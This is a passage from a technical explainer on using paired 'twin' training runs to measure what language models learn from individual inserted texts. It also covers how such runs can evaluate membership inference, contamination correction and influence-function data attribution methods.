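They also had each run check the passage it inserted against a recorded hash, which did not cover the surrounding text. To check the whole row, they reloaded the step-199 checkpoints and recomputed the loss on every token. The recomputed losses matched those recorded during training to within 0.0000043 nats. All 32 runs used the same version of the code, and none stopped and resumed.

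The matching hashes are strong evidence of determinism over the first 199 steps, which four runs repeated exactly for every seed, but weaker evidence for the other 9,300 or so. Speck and Shepard used the same deterministic setup throughout, so there is little reason to expect determinism to fail later. The most direct test would be to train one perturbed model twice and compare the final hashes.

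### Whether Hubble's twins share a seed

Hubble's twins have the same data order, apart from the edited sequences. Wei and colleagues explain in the project's README that the training program shuffles the corpus according to the sequence length and a random seed. They used one Docker image, a package containing the training software, to keep the runs consistent.

There is less evidence about starting weights. Allegro Lab's *Hubble 1B Standard (100B tokens)*, the information page for one of the models, describes the twins as minimal pairs and the perturbed models as "trained identically" apart from the insertions. That page, the README and the paper's account of the training setup never name a seed or mention a deterministic mode. Training programs commonly use one seed for both shuffling and starting weights, so the twins probably share starting weights, but this is unconfirmed. Nothing in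 these descriptions supports calling the runs deterministic.

The weights can show whether a run used the seed requested in its configuration file. The main perturbed models had insertions from the start, so they have no trained checkpoint from before the first one, but Hubble's timing runs do. One 1B model trained on the standard text for the first 36,000 steps and received all its insertions in the last quarter of training. Wei and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints for all their models, so anyone can compare this one with the standard 1B model just before its insertions began.

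If the hashes match, the two runs started from the same weights and training was deterministic up to that step. If they don't match, any difference between the two models' scores on the inserted texts directly measures the noise floor, because neither model has been trained on those texts yet.

A mismatch could come from different starting weights or only from rounding, and comparing the models' activations can help tell which. Speck and Shepard compared their models' activations unit by unit using cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Across layers, the median was between 0.82 and 0.96 for models that shared a seed, and practically zero for models with different seeds. A value near zero for a Hubble pair would therefore suggest different starting weights.

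### One row in one batch

Speck and Shepard trained GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each of eight seeds, they trained one standard model and three perturbed ones. The perturbed models trained on the same text as the standard model, except for one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200. Speck and Shepard chose that step because the learning rate peaked there.

Each perturbed model received a different 194-token passage:

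- A true account of Jimmie Nicol, the drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964.
- A similar account of Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly recorded with the Beatles.
- A string of random keyboard characters.

The passage started at token 400 of a 1,024-token row. The other 830 tokens were the same for all three perturbed models, but the standard model kept the original row. A perturbed model's training data therefore differed from its standard model's by a whole row, but from another perturbed model's only by the passage.

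Two passages can also differ in how strongly they affect the weights. Speck and Shepard matched the two prose passages on how much each changed the whole batch's gradient. Both changed it by about 2.2 percent, and the sizes of the two changes differed by 0.14 percent. They did not match the random characters, which changed the gradient about 10 percent more than the prose did and in a noticeably different direction.

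### Learned within fifty steps

To measure what a model learned from a passage, Speck and Shepard compared the two perturbed models that had trained on prose:

effect of passage A = loss on A of the model trained with B − loss on A of the model trained with A

They calculated this within each seed and averaged over the eight seeds. It is a difference-in-differences, because comparing each perturbed model with the standard one and then subtracting would give the same result. The standard model's loss appears in both comparisons and cancels out.

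| | Invented pianist | Real drummer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at step 199, before the insertion | 0 | 0 |
| Effect at step 249 | 0.039 nats | 0.044 nats |
| Effect at the final step | 0.0095 nats | −0.0093 nats |
| Smallest effect detectable at the final step | 0.025 nats | 0.079 nats |

At step 249, the effect had the same sign for all eight seeds and both passages (p < 0.0001), so one exposure made a passage slightly more predictable. The average probability of each correct token rose by about 4 percent of its former value, far too little for the model to recite the text. At the final step, the effect was not distinguishable from zero for either passage (p = 0.25 and 0.71).

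"Not detected" is much stronger evidence of fading for the pianist passage than for the drummer passage. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect 80 percent of the time. The pianist passage's early effect was 1.6 times its final minimum detectable effect, so it would probably have been detected if it had persisted at full strength. The drummer passage's early effect was only about half its minimum detectable effect, so it would probably have been missed even if it hadn't faded.

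The implied confidence intervals lead to the same conclusion. At the end of training, the interval for the pianist effect is roughly −0.01 to 0.03 nats, which excludes the early value. The interval for the drummer effect is roughly −0.07 to 0.05 nats, which includes the early value. The paper's title, *Learned, Then Lost*, therefore fits the pianist passage well but is plausible but unproven for the drummer passage.

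Speck and Shepard added this measurement after seeing their main results, so it was exploratory. That is a small concern for the step-249 finding, because every seed agreed and the statistical evidence was strong. The experiment doesn't show how quickly the effect faded, because they kept checkpoints from steps 199, 249, 299, 5,049 and 9,535 but reported effects on the passages only for the first two and the last.

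### Why a second perturbed model is the better control

Using the standard twin as the control for a perturbed model, the obvious choice, would have given a false positive here. At the final step, one set of perturbed models differed from the standard models by 0.0522 nats on a passage that those perturbed models had never been trained on. The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds, and its p-value was 0.013 after correction for the nine tests that Speck and Shepard ran.

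That difference is larger than the real learning effect at step 249. A researcher with only the standard model for comparison might have concluded that the model had trained on the passage, or that an effect had lasted to the end of training. Speck and Shepard attribute the difference to drift that the perturbed models share. Random drift alone wouldn't usually push all eight seeds in the same direction, so a common cause seems likely. It could be the 830 tokens of surrounding text, which every perturbed model received and no standard model did. Their experiment can't test this, because no run received that surrounding text without one of the three passages.

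A pair built to study one document should have a third model, trained with a different text of the same length inserted in the same place and at the same step. The researcher scores both perturbed models on both texts. Comparing them cancels the effects of whatever they have in common, including the surrounding text and the removal of the original row. The standard model is still needed to find out whether inserting any text at all has side effects.

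In a project like Hubble, the zero-copy texts correct for this kind of drift only on average over many texts, because a single inserted text and a single zero-copy text could easily drift by different amounts.

### Weight distance and the loss barrier

Speck and Shepard mainly asked about the geometry of the finished models. You can treat the weights of a network with 124 million parameters as the coordinates of a point in a space with 124 million dimensions. The weight distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their points.

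The loss barrier is a measure of whether the models are compatible. To calculate it, one mixes the weights of models A and B in varying proportions and tests each mixture as if it were a model. With α for the share of B, and L for the loss on text that neither model trained on:

barrier = the largest value, over α from 0 to 1, of L((1 − α)A + αB) − [(1 − α)L(A) + αL(B)]

The part in square brackets is the loss one would expect if loss changed evenly between the two models. If both models have a loss of 3.2 nats and the worst mixture has a loss of 3.35, the barrier is 0.15 nats. Two models with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected, meaning that the straight line between them doesn't pass through a much worse model. Researchers picture them in the same basin of a landscape where height is the loss.

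Jonathan Frankle and colleagues (2020) used this measure on copies of one model whose training differed only in random noise. Speck and Shepard applied it to models whose training data differed in one row of text, testing 21 mixtures per pair.

| Models compared | Average weight distance | Average loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and invented pianist | 236.9 | 0.153 |
| Standard and real drummer | 233.4 | 0.146 |
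| Standard and random characters | 234.8 | 0.145 |
| Two standard models with different seeds | 532.9 | 4.930 |

One row of text moved the perturbed models a long way from their standard models but left them in nearly the same basin. On average, the distance between a perturbed model and its standard model was 44.1 percent of the distance between differently seeded models. The barrier was only 3.0 percent as high as the barrier between differently seeded models.

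Both percentages depend on the comparison between seeds, which can mislead because the units inside a network have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections moves the point but leaves every prediction the same. Two models with different seeds may therefore compute similar things with their units in unrelated positions. Speck and Shepard found evidence of this using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score for internal signals that doesn't depend on which unit carries which signal. Models with different seeds scored between 0.88 and 0.99 out of 1, despite having almost no unit-by-unit agreement.

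Part of the 532.9 therefore reflects only how the units are arranged. Lining up the units first would reduce it and raise the 44.1 percent, so Speck and Shepard treat the 44.1 percent as a lower bound. The 3.0 percent makes the barrier look smaller than another comparison might, because when the seeds differ, the worst mixtures have a loss of about 8.1 nats and barely work as language models. A barrier of 0.15 nats is tiny by comparison, but it is still several times as large as the effect of training on the passage.

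### Why distance does not show what a model learned

At every saved checkpoint, the average distances for the true story, the false one and the noise were within about 2 percent of one another. Distance also grew over time while learning faded. For the invented pianist, the distance was 1.4 at step 249, when the model had measurably learned the passage, and 236.9 at the end, when the experiment could no longer detect that learning.

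| Step | Distance from the standard model (invented pianist) |
|---|---|
| 199 | 0 |
| 249 | 1.4 |
| 299 | 8.7 |
| 5,049 | 219.7 |
| 9,535 | 236.9 |

At step 200, the training loss of the prose models differed from that of the standard models by about 0.0008 nats because one row of the batch was different. By step 210, both were training on the same text again, and the difference had dropped to about 0.00007. It then grew more than a hundredfold, to about 0.01 near step 300, before declining to about 0.0015 by the end. Speck and Shepard don't have an explanation for the dip at step 210, but someone who stopped checking there would have wrongly concluded that the disturbance was dying out.

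The registered test also found no effect of content. Before training the 32 models, Speck and Shepard chose one main comparison, the barrier for the invented pianist minus the barrier for the real drummer. The difference was 0.0068 (p = 0.51), and which passage had the higher barrier varied from seed to seed. The experiment could reliably detect only a difference of 0.032 or more, about a fifth of the average barrier. The loss on ordinary unseen text differed by 0.0004 nats, below the detection threshold of 0.0013.

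Speck and Shepard used one pair of passages, one model size, one corpus and one insertion step, so their results don't show that content never affects the barrier. They had registered the comparison as one between a true and a false statement, but after seeing the result they recast it as one between a person who appears in the training data and one who doesn't. Jimmie Nicol's full name occurs four times in the corpus, three of them in a single article about him, and Gizmo Harrington's never occurs. Because the true passage is also the one about the familiar person, even a clear difference could have been due to either truth or familiarity.

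A large weight difference between twins is not evidence of a large effect on behavior, and it does not indicate which text caused it. Speck and Shepard warn against using weight distance to check whether a model has unlearned something or to diagnose what changed between checkpoints. A test on the inserted content detected the effect at step 249, when the weights had barely changed.

### What an estimator should predict for these runs

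The same runs could test methods that estimate a training example's effect without retraining, though Speck and Shepard didn't run any such method. Influence functions and similar methods estimate a change in behavior, usually in the loss, so their estimates shouldn't be scored against the 44.1 percent.

A method should predict the passage effect at a stated point in training. For the model at step 249, it should predict an advantage of about 0.04 nats for the passage the model trained on. For the finished model, predicting 0.04 would be wrong for the pianist, but the data are too noisy to rule it out for the drummer. A method that works only on the finished model is therefore tested when the measured effect is smallest and hardest to tell from zero.

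The method also has to estimate the same effect that the experiment measured. Speck and Shepard replaced a row, so comparing a perturbed model with its standard model gives the effect of adding one row and removing another. Estimating the effect of only removing the inserted row is slightly different. The comparison between the two prose models is cleaner, and here the method should predict how the loss on passage A would change if passage B had been in its place.

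The false positive of 0.0522 nats would have made such a test unreliable. Against the standard model, a method that correctly predicted no effect for the unseen passage would have scored badly, and one that mistook general drift for learning might have scored well.

### Choosing a noise floor

The noise floor depends on how the researcher built the pair. If the twins have different seeds, the floor is the full variation between seeds. If they share a seed but the hardware doesn't repeat its calculations exactly, it is the difference between two copies of the standard run. With a shared seed and deterministic training, two standard runs would be identical, but zero is too low a floor because inserting any text makes the twins drift apart. The random characters in Speck and Shepard's experiment provide a better floor, since models trained on them moved as far as the others without any prose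 to learn.

Devin Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied this drift by changing weights directly instead of inserting text. According to Speck and Shepard, Kwok's team altered a model's weights at a chosen step, trained the altered and unaltered copies deterministically, and measured how far apart they ended up. The models became less sensitive to such changes as training went on. Speck and Shepard made their change after about 2 percent of training, when a model should be especially sensitive. A passage inserted near the end would probably move the weights much less, and the model would have less time to forget it, so their 44.1 percent shouldn't be applied to late insertions.

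For *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues assembled fifty pretraining runs in which they deliberately varied only the seed. Before training a twin pair, researchers can compute their intended score on such models to see how much it varies between seeds. If it varies by five points, a three-point gap between twins with different seeds will mean little.

The floor also depends on how many texts go into the score. Banaei and colleagues compared two OLMo runs with different seeds and found them almost identical when averaged over many unseen texts. In Speck and Shepard's models, the final effect for a single passage had a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.02 nats for the pianist and 0.07 for the drummer. The models and comparisons differ, but they illustrate why a pair can be very reliable for averages and nearly useless for one document.

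### How many seeds and how many texts

The number of seeds follows from that variation. For an experiment that compares two models within each seed, the smallest effect it can detect 80 percent of the time, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference across seeds and n is the number of seeds. With few seeds the multiplier is larger, about 3.3 for eight, because σ is itself uncertain. Applying this to the variation in Speck and Shepard's final models gives the following thresholds.

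| Seeds | Invented pianist | Real drummer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.025 nats | 0.079 nats |
| 16 | 0.016 nats | 0.051 nats |
| 32 | 0.011 nats | 0.035 nats |

About 21 seeds would have been needed to show that the drummer effect had fallen below its early value of 0.044 nats. Far fewer were needed soon after the insertion, because the models had not yet drifted far apart. At step 249, the standard deviation for the pianist was about 0.009 nats, and four seeds would very likely have been enough to detect the effect. Saving a checkpoint shortly after the insertion can therefore be more useful than adding many runs.

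Some effects are too small to be worth confirming. If the true difference in barrier between the two prose passages were the observed 0.0068, confirming it would take about 130 seeds, with three models per seed.

More seeds also can't make up for using only one pair of passages, because a claim about true and false statements in general needs many true and false statements. More seeds only show how reliably these two texts produce a result. Next time, Speck and Shepard would spend the same budget on more pairs, because comparing models within a seed had removed almost no noise for the final barrier. The standard deviation of the difference between the two passages' results was 0.0277, and it would have been 0.0286 if the results had been unrelated within each seed. A new pair of passages on a new seed would therefore use as much of the budget as repeating the old pair, and would support a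 broader conclusion.

That argument applies to the barrier at the end of training. For the passage effect at step 249, the shared starting point kept the noise so low, so each pair of passages should still have its own matched set of models. Using a different pair for each of eight seeds would take as many runs as using one pair for all eight. The results would probably vary more, since they would include real differences between passages, but a general claim has to hold across those differences.

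Hubble is at the opposite extreme, with thousands of inserted texts but only one run for each combination of model size, corpus size and data. That many texts make it possible to measure precisely what these particular models memorized, but not how much the results would change with another seed. Large effects, such as near-perfect recall at high copy counts, are unlikely to depend on the seed, but small ones might, including the slight advantage of the 32-layer model over the 16-layer one. Repeating one 1B pair with two or three more seeds would give a rough estimate of that uncertainty.

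## Scoring methods that detect or trace training data

Membership inference methods estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. A twin pair with randomly assigned texts works well for scoring them, because the insertion records show the correct answer for every text. Training-data attribution methods are harder to score because they predict how a model's output would change if certain documents had been missing from training, and one pair can check that prediction for only one group of documents.

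### Four scores for guessing membership

A model usually predicts a text better after training on it, and the simplest methods rely on that alone. Wei and colleagues tested four of them on Hubble. Each computes a score using only the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens, and a higher score suggests that the text was in the training data.

- Loss is the average log-probability of the tokens, which is the usual loss with its sign flipped.
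- MinK% averages only the k percent of tokens with the lowest log-probabilities.
- MinK%++ first rescales each token's log-probability to (log p − μ) / σ, then averages the lowest k percent. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability at that position if the model drew the token from its own predictions.
- Zlib divides the log-probability by the size of the text after an ordinary compression program, zlib, has shrunk it.

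The last three methods are meant to correct for text that is easy to predict anyway. A legal disclaimer gets a good Loss score even from a model that never saw that copy. Zlib gives it a worse score because repetitive text compresses to very little.

MinK% scores a text using only the k% of its tokens with the lowest log-probabilities. Suppose a ten-token sentence has nine tokens with a log-probability of −1 and an unusual surname at −9. If training raises the surname to −4 and leaves the rest unchanged, the Loss score rises from −1.8 to −1.3, while MinK% with k set to 10 rises from −9 to −4. MinK% is more sensitive than Loss to one rare word, but also noisier, since it depends on fewer tokens.

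Researchers usually grade these scores by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It has a simpler meaning:

AUC = the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member

An AUC of 0.6 means that, given one text from each group, the method picks the right one 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

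### Why splitting texts by date misled researchers

Before models like Hubble, researchers rarely had non-members that resembled the members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark from 2024, labeled Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members. A program could score well without using the model at all, by looking for recent years in the text. A model may also predict later articles less accurately because they describe events that were not in its training data, whether or not it trained on the earlier articles.

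Later analyses found these problems, and also found that most methods barely beat guessing on Pythia, whose training and test texts were split at random. WikiMIA is still used, though. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) reports AUCs for MinK% between 0.844 and 0.847 on it for three models. On unpopular books in Hubble's 8B model, MinK% reached an AUC of 0.629 over all inserted passages and 0.539 on passages inserted once. The date split may not explain the whole gap, because a Wikipedia article can appear on the web many times. But a benchmark split by date can't show how much of an AUC of 0.84 comes from the dates.

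### Membership inference on Hubble

Wei and colleagues built 12 test settings by combining four models, the 1B and 8B twins trained on 500 billion tokens, with three kinds of text: passages from unpopular books, synthetic biographies and MMLU questions. The inserted texts were the members, and the texts assigned zero copies were the non-members. Because texts were assigned to the two groups at random, a method could not use dates or topics to tell them apart.

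The standard models serve as a negative control. They trained on neither group, so a sound method should get an AUC of 0.5 on them. The table shows MinK%++ results on the book passages. For the standard model, "copies" means the number of copies its perturbed twin received.

| Copies | 8B perturbed | 1B perturbed | 8B standard (should be 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.513 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.493 |
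| 16 | 0.813 | 0.605 | 0.499 |
| 64 | 0.987 | 0.825 | 0.484 |
| 256 | 0.949 | 1.0 | 0.543 |
| All inserted texts | 0.666 | 0.575 | 0.504 |

The standard model's values scatter around 0.5, as expected. Its overall MinK%++ values for the other two kinds of text were 0.503 and 0.506. Wei and colleagues' appendix has no such table for the 1B standard model.

The 0.543 at 256 copies looks high but is probably chance, because that group is small. When a method is only guessing, the standard error of its AUC is about

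√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

for m members and n non-members. With 100 members and 2,800 non-members this comes to 0.03, and with 1,000 members it falls to 0.01.

The standard model's AUC is also a better baseline than 0.5. At one copy, the perturbed 8B model's AUC is 0.545, but the standard model's is 0.517 on the same passages, perhaps because the inserted ones happened to be slightly easier to predict. That leaves a difference of 0.028 to attribute to training. The same comparison gives about 0.07 for biographies and for MMLU questions. Wei and colleagues call detection at one copy near-random, which fairly describes its usefulness, but there seems to be a faint signal in the 8B model. A faint signal is expected if a single exposure improves a text's predictability by only a few hundredths of a nat, as in the OLMo experiment.

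The AUC for all inserted texts, 0.666, depends on the benchmark as much as on the method. It is the average of the five AUCs above it, weighted by the number of texts in each group, and most of Hubble's inserted texts have only one or four copies. A larger share of heavily repeated texts would raise the average without any improvement in MinK%++. Anyone reporting an AUC should therefore give it for each number of copies.

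MinK%++ was usually the best of the four, but it got worse in the 8B model between 64 and 256 copies, while Loss reached 1.0. Wei and colleagues found this surprising but didn't explain it. Dividing by σ could be the cause. After 256 copies, the model is nearly certain of most tokens, so σ is close to zero, and dividing by it can make a small deviation in log-probability very large. The 1B model, which memorizes less, didn't show the decline.

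With both twins, a more direct score is available: the log-probability of a text in the perturbed model minus its log-probability in the standard model. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) included this score as an upper bound on the simpler ones, but at 16 copies MinK%++ exceeded it on MMLU (0.789 against 0.741). On HellaSwag, also at 16 copies, the difference score was higher (0.825 against 0.764). The subtraction removes the effect of how hard the text is to predict in general, but the score averages over all tokens, so a large change in a few of them may barely affect it.

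### Correcting an inflated test score

Knowing that a model trained on some of its test questions isn't enough to work out what it would have scored otherwise. Wei, Li and colleagues suggest that developers spike the training data by deliberately inserting some test questions a known number of times, then use those questions to learn what memorization looks like in that model. Hubble can be used to test this method, because the corrected score should match the standard model's accuracy.

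The correction uses up to two predictions about each question. The first, m, is the probability that the question was in the training data. It comes from a membership score such as MinK%++ by way of Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to the spiked questions. The second, c, is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen the question. One way to get it is from another language model, whose confidence in the right answer indicates how hard the question is. Let y be 1 if the contaminated model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. Wei, Li and colleagues compare four estimates of the clean score:

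- Naive: the average of y, with no correction.
- Inverse propensity weighting: the average of y, with each question weighted by 1 − m.
- Imputation: the average of c.
- Combined: the average of mc + (1 − m)y.

If the model answers a question correctly, with m = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the naive estimate counts the answer as 1. Weighting also counts it as correct but gives it a tenth of the weight of a question that is certainly clean. The combined estimate counts it as 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37.

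The evaluation used the 8B twins trained on 500 billion tokens. Half of the questions went to calibration, and 1,000 simulated tests were drawn from the other half, with 500 questions each, 30 percent of them contaminated. The table gives the root-mean-square error on MMLU in percentage points, with m taken from MinK%++ and c from Qwen3 8B.

| Contaminated questions | Naive | Weighting | Imputation | Combined |
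|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium ones, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

When contamination is random and heavy, the combined estimate removes most of the error. With only one copy, there is little to correct. Corrections are less reliable when contamination correlates with question difficulty. If the easy questions leaked, every correction makes the estimate worse, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. If the hard ones leaked, even the best correction is off by more than 10 points. A developer who doesn't know which questions leaked may not know which row applies.

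A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a good correction. On heavily contaminated PopQA questions, MinK%++ and MinK% both had AUCs above 0.99, but the error left after weighting was 18.2 points with MinK%++ and 8.6 with MinK%. AUC depends only on how a method ranks the texts, while the correction needs accurate probabilities. The calibration questions included many with few copies, which look almost the same as clean ones, and this probably made the fitted curve underconfident about the obvious cases.

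The membership score needed only about 10 spiked questions for calibration, while the correctness predictor needed several hundred. A developer may not need to spike the contaminated test itself. When MinK% was calibrated on inserted Wikipedia passages, the error on heavily contaminated MMLU was 5.5 points, close to the 4.7 from calibrating on MMLU. But calibrating on Wikipedia left exactly the naive error with MinK%++, and it made scores worse with MinK% when questions had only one copy.

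Without spiked questions, a developer has to guess the cutoff for treating a question as contaminated. Wei, Li and colleagues adapted an earlier rule that picks the cutoff at which contamination seems to inflate the model's score most. The rule typically flagged about 60 percent of questions when 30 percent were contaminated.

The simulation is somewhat easier than a real case would be. For clean questions, it used the standard model's answers in place of the perturbed model's, which removed ordinary disagreement between the twins along with any spillover. Wei, Li and colleagues do this deliberately because they regard spillover as real learning that needs no correction. All the contamination was word for word, so the results don't cover models trained on paraphrased questions.

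### What an influence function calculates

Attribution starts from a particular output, such as an answer to a question, and asks which training documents made a difference to it. The influence function, which estimates this without retraining, has a compact formula. As Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set it out, the predicted effect of deleting document z is

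change in loss on the output ≈ (1/N) × gᵀ H⁻¹ h

Here N is the number of training examples. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the output, which lists how fast that loss changes with each weight, and h is the same for document z. The matrix H, called the Hessian, holds the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying h by the inverse of H estimates how the weights would change without the document. Multiplying that change by g estimates the change in loss on the output, which is positive if the document helped.

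A model with one weight illustrates the formula and its error. Suppose the training data are ten numbers with an average of 5, and one of them is 14. The model learns the single value with the smallest total squared distance to the data, which is 5. If the loss is half the squared distance, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula predicts that deleting 14 would move the weight to 5 + (1/10) × (−9) = 4.1. Retraining on the other nine numbers gives 4.

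A language model's Hessian is far too large to write out in full, with about 15 quadrillion entries for a model with 124 million weights. Practical methods approximate it from the training gradients and add a small number to the diagonal (damping) so that it can be inverted. Many also compress the gradients. *LoRIF* stores a simplified version of each document's compressed gradient, which leaves room for less severe compression elsewhere. It was at least as accurate as an earlier method while using up to 20 times less storage.

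### The question influence functions answer

Retraining often disagreed with influence functions on neural networks, and by 2022 some researchers had concluded that the estimates were fragile. Bae and colleagues split the disagreement into five parts. Two are errors of calculation, from treating the response as a straight line and from inverting the curvature only roughly. The other three come from answering a different question:

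- The formula describes a change starting from the finished weights, while retraining starts from scratch.
- Damping penalizes moving far from the finished weights.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also reflects the effect of further training.

Across small image, regression and language models, these three accounted for most of the disagreement. For a two-layer language model, the last mattered most.

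They then wrote down the question that influence functions do answer. The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, is the set of weights θ that minimizes

D(θ) − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ stands for the finished weights. D(θ) measures how far the model's predictions on its training data have moved, and the last term measures how far the weights have moved. The middle term rewards doing badly on document z. In effect, the finished model has to unlearn one document while changing as little else as possible.

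In each experiment, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples one at a time. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss was −0.55 for retraining from scratch and 0.98 for the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this reading when it applied the method to large language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) used the PBRF as its reference for judging estimates of the effect of a whole group of documents.

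Bae and colleagues reasonably argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples, but the right standard depends on the claim. "The model knows this because it trained on that document" is a claim about what would have happened without the document, so the relevant evidence is a twin run trained without it. A method can match the PBRF almost perfectly and still wrongly predict how the twin behaves.

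### Noise in the retrained answer

A method can also agree poorly with retraining because the retrained models themselves vary. In the experiment by Speck and Shepard, a passage's measured effect on the final loss varied from seed to seed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues that, because of this randomness, agreement with retrained models doesn't guarantee that a method is better at finding the right documents.

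There is a limit to how well even a perfect method could score. Suppose the true effects of different documents have a standard deviation of s, and the noise in one measured effect has a standard deviation of n. If the researcher averages over r seeds, the correlation between the true and measured effects is about

s / √(s² + n²/r)

With invented values of s = 0.01 nats and n = 0.05, a perfect method would correlate at about 0.2 with single retrainings. With 50 seeds, as in LoRIF's retraining test, the correlation would be about 0.8. Because of this noise, a correlation near zero against a single set of runs, like those in Bae and colleagues' comparison, doesn't by itself show that a method fails.

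### Comparing predictions with many retrained models

The usual way around weak effects is to remove many documents at once. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, does this with random subsets:

1. The attribution method gives every training document a score for one chosen output.
2. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and trains a model on each subset.
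3. For each subset, the researcher adds up the scores of its documents. This sum is the prediction.
4. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the retrained models' actual results on that output. Researchers usually average it over many outputs.

A small invented example has four documents, A to D, with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

| Documents used in training | Sum of scores | Log-likelihood of the output after retraining |
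|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| A and C | 0.6 | −2.3 |
| B and D | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| C and D | 0.1 | −2.9 |

The method ranks the second and third subsets in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8. A perfect ranking would give 1 and an uninformative one about 0.

The name comes from datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel learns the documents' scores from retrained models by fitting a linear equation that predicts each model's output from the documents it trained on. This requires many models, so researchers mostly use the idea to grade methods that need less compute. The 400 models behind counterfactual memorization suit such a test because each trained on a random quarter of the data, and the same set of models can be used for any number of outputs.

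A rank correlation computed from only a few retrained models is unreliable. Even if a method's scores are uninformative, the correlation varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√(M − 1) for M models, which is 0.33 for ten models and 0.1 for about a hundred.

### What one pair can show about attribution

A single twin pair supplies only two training sets, one with the inserted texts and one without. Two points always lie on a straight line, so an LDS from one pair is meaningless. However, for each output, the researcher can compare the measured difference between the two runs with the summed scores of the inserted texts.

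Comparing a method's scores with the differences between twin runs across thousands of outputs shows whether the method identifies which outputs the inserted texts affected, but not whether it attributes them to the right text. If one method attributes an answer entirely to a single biography and another spreads the same total influence evenly over every inserted document, both predict the same difference between the twin runs. Distinguishing them requires training another model with only that biography inserted, or with all the inserted documents except that biography.

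Hubble's extra models go partway toward this. The 1B models that received only copyright texts, only private data or only test sets let researchers check whether a method credits a gain on MMLU to the test sets and not to the books. This compares only three large groups, which is much coarser than ranking individual documents.

Repeated texts are also a problem, because deleting one of 256 copies changes almost nothing while the other 255 remain. A method could score each copy correctly and the scores could still add up to a tiny total, even though deleting all 256 would erase the memory. Bae and colleagues saw a related failure in a small image network, where the straight-line approximation got sharply worse as they removed a larger share of the data. A fair test has to specify whether the method should predict the effect of deleting one copy or all of them.

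### Recent checks against retrained models

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a simple form of the retraining test. For a text that the model generated, the test removes the documents that the attribution method ranks highest and trains a new model from scratch with the same settings. If the new model has a higher loss on that text, the removed documents mattered. The grammar experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used a similar test with groups of documents.

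This kind of test checks only the top of the ranking. If other documents contain the same information, the retrained model may do just as well without the removed ones, even though the method correctly identified sources. The loss will also change a little whichever documents the researcher removes, so they also need to retrain with an equal number of random documents removed.

Full retraining served mainly to validate the tail-patch score, a measure that takes less compute. To compute it, one trains the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked documents and records how much the probability of the output changes. LoRIF uses this score for its largest test, on a model with 70 billion parameters, where retraining many times is infeasible. But the score measures a document's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect when the model originally trained on it.

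*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses a benchmark that is closer to twin runs, because it keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the corpus at a time, such as how many documents repeat a fact or how many misleading ones surround it. Both repetition and misleading documents made attribution worse. Scoring each token separately and combining only the highest scores improved attribution, which suggests that averaging over a whole document hides the few tokens that matter, much as it can in membership inference.

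Other papers judge attribution by its uses. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at all three, and simpler techniques were competitive in some respects. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the test should be whether attribution improves pretraining decisions at equal cost. It adds that the examples that have influenced a model most so far need not be the best ones to train it on next. A test of usefulness could therefore pass a method that traces nothing correctly or fail one that traces accurately.

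Inserted texts can test methods for tracing facts because the source is known. For example, only one Hubble biography contains a given random identifier. But a keyword search would also find that biography, without using the model. Hubble's timing runs could distinguish tracing a text's effect on the model from matching its words. When texts were inserted only in the first quarter of training, their measured effect on their own loss was about zero by the end. A keyword search would still return the biography, and an influence function might too, because with damping the formula always predicts that deleting a document would raise the loss on that same document, regardless of when the model trained on it. Methods that track the model across its saved checkpoints have the information to do better, and these runs would show whether they do.

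## Scoring methods that locate or remove knowledge

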